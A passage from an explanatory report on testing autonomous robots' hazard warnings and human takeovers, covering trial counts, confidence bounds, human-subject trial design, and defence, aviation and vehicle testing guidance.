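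For movement, testers need a simulation that starts at the moment of the takeover and leaves the person out. If, for example, they run it 100 times with varying sensor noise and wheel slip, and the robot reaches the stairs in 70 runs, they can label that takeover necessary. If 30 of the 50 takeovers prevented a fall, the failure rate is 33 in 200, or 16.5%.

Testers should also check the simulation. They can simulate the 150 uninterrupted approaches and compare the results with what happened, but those were mostly the easier cases. They should also let some hard cases continue without interruption, using padded dummy stairs instead of real ones.

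Another way to let trials run longer is *runtime assurance*, which the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes as a predictable layer of software around the system under test. This layer monitors the system and can force it into a safe state. It allows more aggressive tests, but if it intervenes too early, it cuts the trial short just as a person would. Testers should set it to act at the last moment when it can still prevent damage.

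### How many trials are enough

If the robot's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Thirty perfect trials therefore show only that the robot misses fewer than about 1 warning in 10. To show a rate below 1%, testers need about 300 trials without a miss, or about 470 with one. A good robot can still fail by bad luck:

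| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

A robot that misses 1 time in 200, half the allowed rate, will fail the shortest test almost four times in five. To pass reliably, makers therefore need a robot that misses several times less often than the limit allows, or a longer test.

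The two sides should choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 299 trials, see one miss and then extend the test to 473, a robot that misses exactly 1 in 100 gets a second chance to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The limit on false warnings takes longer to verify. Showing a rate below 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 patrols without a false warning, or two months of hourly patrols.

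### Rare conditions and monthly updates

Real fires are too rare to supply 300 trials, so testers have to make smoke. Each trial takes 20 minutes, including the time to fill the corridor with smoke and clear it afterward, so 300 trials take 100 hours.

Splitting those trials between conditions weakens the result for each one. If testers spread 300 approaches evenly over five kinds of smoke and see no misses, they have shown a miss rate below 1% for that mixture, but only below about 5% for each kind, because each had just 60 trials. Any condition that could kill someone therefore needs 300 trials of its own.

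The bound also covers only conditions like those in the trials. If all 300 trials use the same smoke machine, they provide no evidence about the black smoke from a burning cable. A few trials with real burning cable, at a fire-training site, would show whether the smoke machine is a fair substitute.

According to Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and engineers should retest whatever an update or other change affects. If the robot's makers release an update every month, repeating the full smoke test would take two and a half working weeks each month. If they ran 25 trials per update instead, they would have 300 a year, but spread across 12 versions. If the current version had no misses in its 25 trials, that would show only that its miss rate is below about 11%.

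The makers can reduce the work by keeping the warning software separate and changing it rarely. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends this practice, called *code isolation*. The makers can also replay all the recorded approaches through the old and new versions. If every warning comes at the same moment in both, the earlier evidence still largely applies. If 12 of the 300 change, testers should rerun those 12 in the corridor and add some new ones, because old recordings can't reveal a weakness in conditions nobody recorded.

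Software agents are easier to retest. A company can run 300 filing tasks overnight, each on its own copy of the drive, so it should repeat the test after every update, even if updates come monthly. The hard part is writing 300 tasks that differ enough to count as independent.

### Testing with people

In a trial, the handover should surprise participants. Drivers respond more slowly to a takeover request if they haven't experienced one earlier in the experiment, so only each participant's first response is a good guide to ordinary use. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of supervisors respond in time, testers need 59 participants with no failures, or 93 with one failure.

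The surprise should come after a long uneventful period, because participants in a 20-minute session are still alert and know that something has to happen soon. If the session lasts four hours and the smoke appears in the fourth, they have had time to get bored. Participants can consent in advance to unexpected events without learning what those events will be, and testers should explain everything afterwards.

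Participants should also do the rest of the plant supervisor's job, which includes overseeing six robots, answering the phone and filling in the shift log. In at least one version of the trial, all six robots should call for help at the same time. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. A supervisor who can handle one smoke alarm in 40 seconds may need four minutes to handle six.

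The participants should be ordinary users with ordinary training, including the newest and those on the night shift. The robot's engineers would respond better than these users because they know what "contrast low" means. Testers should give participants the shortest warning that the requirement allows. If the robot usually warns 75 seconds ahead but is allowed to warn only 60, the trial should use 60.

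To find out whether the warning helps, testers need to compare it with a version that gives none. Because the surprise works only once, different people have to use each version. A third group should have the warning system but experience a night on which it fails, since people may watch less closely when they trust an alarm. With 40 people in each group, the results might be:

| Group | Stopped the robot in time |
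|---|---|
| Warning works | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| No warning system | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Warning system fails silently | 10 of 40 (25%) |

In this invented example, the warning raises success by 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 53. It also makes people less watchful, because only 25% notice the problem when the alarm fails, compared with 55% of those who never had an alarm. If the alarm misses a share *m* of real problems, the overall success rate with it is:

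0.90 × (1 − *m*) + 0.25 × *m*

This stays above 55% until the alarm misses more than half of all problems, so the plant should install the alarm. But the trial needed the third group to measure how much harm each miss would do.

A laboratory session cannot reproduce a year without an incident, so the plant can run unannounced drills after installation, such as showing the supervisor a recording of smoke while the real robot waits in a safe place. If people take much longer to respond in the drills than they did in the trial, the plant should lengthen the required lead time.

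### What defence evaluators propose

Many of these ideas also appear in work by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon on testing. Sparrow and colleagues argue that even random sampling can't cover the situations an advanced autonomous system might face, because nobody is likely to know how often each one will occur in use.

That is a serious objection to relying on trial counts alone, because three hundred perfect trials show a low miss rate only for the mix of conditions tested. The objection is weaker for a narrow function such as the stairwell warning, where testers can list most of the conditions that matter. Sparrow and colleagues accept that traditional tests still work for simple systems with few variables.

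For complex systems, they propose building an argument for dependability from all the available evidence, including analysis, simulation and live tests. Defence engineers already do this for explosives, where the permitted chance of a catastrophe is often less than 1 in a million. It would take about 3 million successful trials to show that the risk is that low from trials alone.

Sparrow and colleagues also want testers to record how both the machine and the person reached their decisions. If the robot drives on in smoke, the fault could lie in what it perceived, how it reasoned or which action it selected, and each needs a different repair. These records can also help locate a delay in the handover. A log might record smoke on the meter at 0 seconds, an alarm at 10, the supervisor's first look at 45 and a stop command at 55. Most of that delay is the 35 seconds in which the alarm didn't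 attract the supervisor's attention, so a faster smoke detector would save little.

A second IDA document, a 2021 briefing, deals with the team itself. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, sort measures into three groups:

- *capability*, or what the team's members can do when the test begins, such as how well each knows the mission
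- *interaction*, or how they work together, including whether they share an accurate picture of the situation and can transfer workload
- *performance*, or what results, such as success, speed and the quality of decisions

They argue that mission results alone can't reveal a team's weaknesses. For example, a supervisor might happen to look at the right screen and stop the inspection robot seconds before it reaches the stairs, although its alarm never sounded. The mission succeeds despite the failed interaction, but the robot would fall on a night when the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

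Wojton and colleagues list dozens of measures, from trust to physical fitness, but do not set passing scores for them. A builder would not have time to measure them all. For a warning system, the most useful are probably how accurately the person understands the situation, how long they take to intervene correctly, and how heavy their workload is when the alarm sounds.

### Current defence guidance

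Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. They also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. For systems in service, the manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for further testing.

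The September 2025 guidebook, which covers earlier tests during development, recommends testing whether a system supervised by a person can detect anomalies and alert people, and whether those people can respond effectively. It also recommends automated searches for conditions in which performance changes quickly, and tests that deliberately cause network failures, invalid inputs and crashes. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for testing *calibrated trust* (trust that matches what the system can do) while developers can still change the design cheaply.

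These documents describe what testers should examine but set no general limit on missed warnings or lead times, so each programme must choose its own. The guidebook also says the Pentagon's measures of human-machine teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature.

The manual and the guidebook largely exclude language-model agents. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods mature, and the guidebook excludes office systems and decision aids that take no physical action. A company testing a filing agent can use their methods but can't claim to have met a defence standard for its kind of system.

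As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year, according to GAO, the US Congress's watchdog.

### Aviation and driving

US aviation has less guidance specific to learned systems. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and planned work, but it sets no number of trials for testing a warning function. The agency's older rules for large aircraft still apply to alerts. Under those rules, alerts must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, and designers must limit the effects of false alerts.

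The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft also required them to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, and to report serious events in service.

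According to a record of the forum's March meeting posted on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. This is reasonable, because a fixed set of track tests can't cover everything a driverless car will meet, and manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it. But a regulator has to judge each argument on its merits, and two manufacturers may define a missed warning differently. A safety case would be easier to judge if it stated the number of trials, the number of misses and the upper bound for each important condition.

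The simulations that support such a case also have limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal that would have manufacturers document what each set of simulation tools covers and where it falls short.

The UN vote doesn't by itself change US law. Countries that support the global version are expected to start their own process for adopting it, and any that can't must explain why, as NHTSA (2026) noted in its request for comments on the draft. The agency has begun work on US performance requirements for automated driving, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Until it completes them, US manufacturers have no federal performance standard to meet for this kind of warning.

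### How tests mislead

A robot can pass every stage of testing and still fail in the plant, because a test may measure something easier than the job. Each common cause leaves a sign that testers can look for.

Tests that engineers write from their own list of known limits will mostly confirm what they already know. One sign of this problem is that unexpected incidents still happen at the plant after the tests have stopped revealing anything new. Another is that the tests cover only conditions the machine already monitors, such as smoke and darkness if it has a smoke meter and a light sensor, and leave out others, such as glare. Someone outside the team should have time and money to look for failures, and every unexpected incident should become a new test.

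Testing only in ideal conditions similarly leads people to overestimate a system, according to the Pentagon's guidebook. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says technical measures may not reflect how well a system performs in operation. One sign of this is a system that scores high in the test corridor but draws frequent complaints from supervisors.

A detector can also become tuned to its test set. Each time testers tell the developers which trials failed, the developers can adjust the detector to pass those trials, and after ten rounds the set has become training data. Testers can spot this when the detector does worse on new trials than on old ones, such as missing 9 in 300 on a fresh set but 1 in 300 on the familiar one. The 2024 Pentagon manual therefore requires an independent test set that shares nothing with the earlier sets and that the developers never see. Developers could still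 tune the detector to this set if testers reported results case by case, so testers should report only the totals and add new cases regularly.

Participants who expect a failure will watch for it. Testers can detect this by staging a second failure after the first. If people respond to both equally fast, they were probably expecting the first one too. Screen recordings or eye tracking can confirm this, for example by showing that participants look at the robot every 10 seconds while supervisors at work look every 5 minutes.

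Some incidents go unrecorded when the machine is in service. Supervisors may not report a near miss that ended well, and automatic logs may not show that a warning failed to sound. A mismatch between the two sources is a sign of missing incidents and can be used to estimate how many there are. Suppose the logs contain 30 incidents and supervisors report 20, with 12 appearing in both. The logs include 12 of the supervisors' 20 incidents, or 60%. If the two sources are independent, the logs also include about 60% of all incidents, so the true total is about 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The two sources together contain 38, so about 12 incidents went unrecorded.

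A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order for automated vehicles, dropping some crash types that had seldom led to further action. Most crashes remain reportable, but comparisons of totals before and after that date should exclude the dropped types. Even under unchanged rules, a manufacturer may lack the data to identify every crash, as Tesla told the agency.

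Outsiders can check for these signs only if they can see the results. In August 2026, the Pentagon's independent test office removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Two members of Congress objected, saying that such reports are one of the office's most important functions. A buyer who can't rely on published results should require access to the raw trial records in the contract, including records of trials that a person stopped early.
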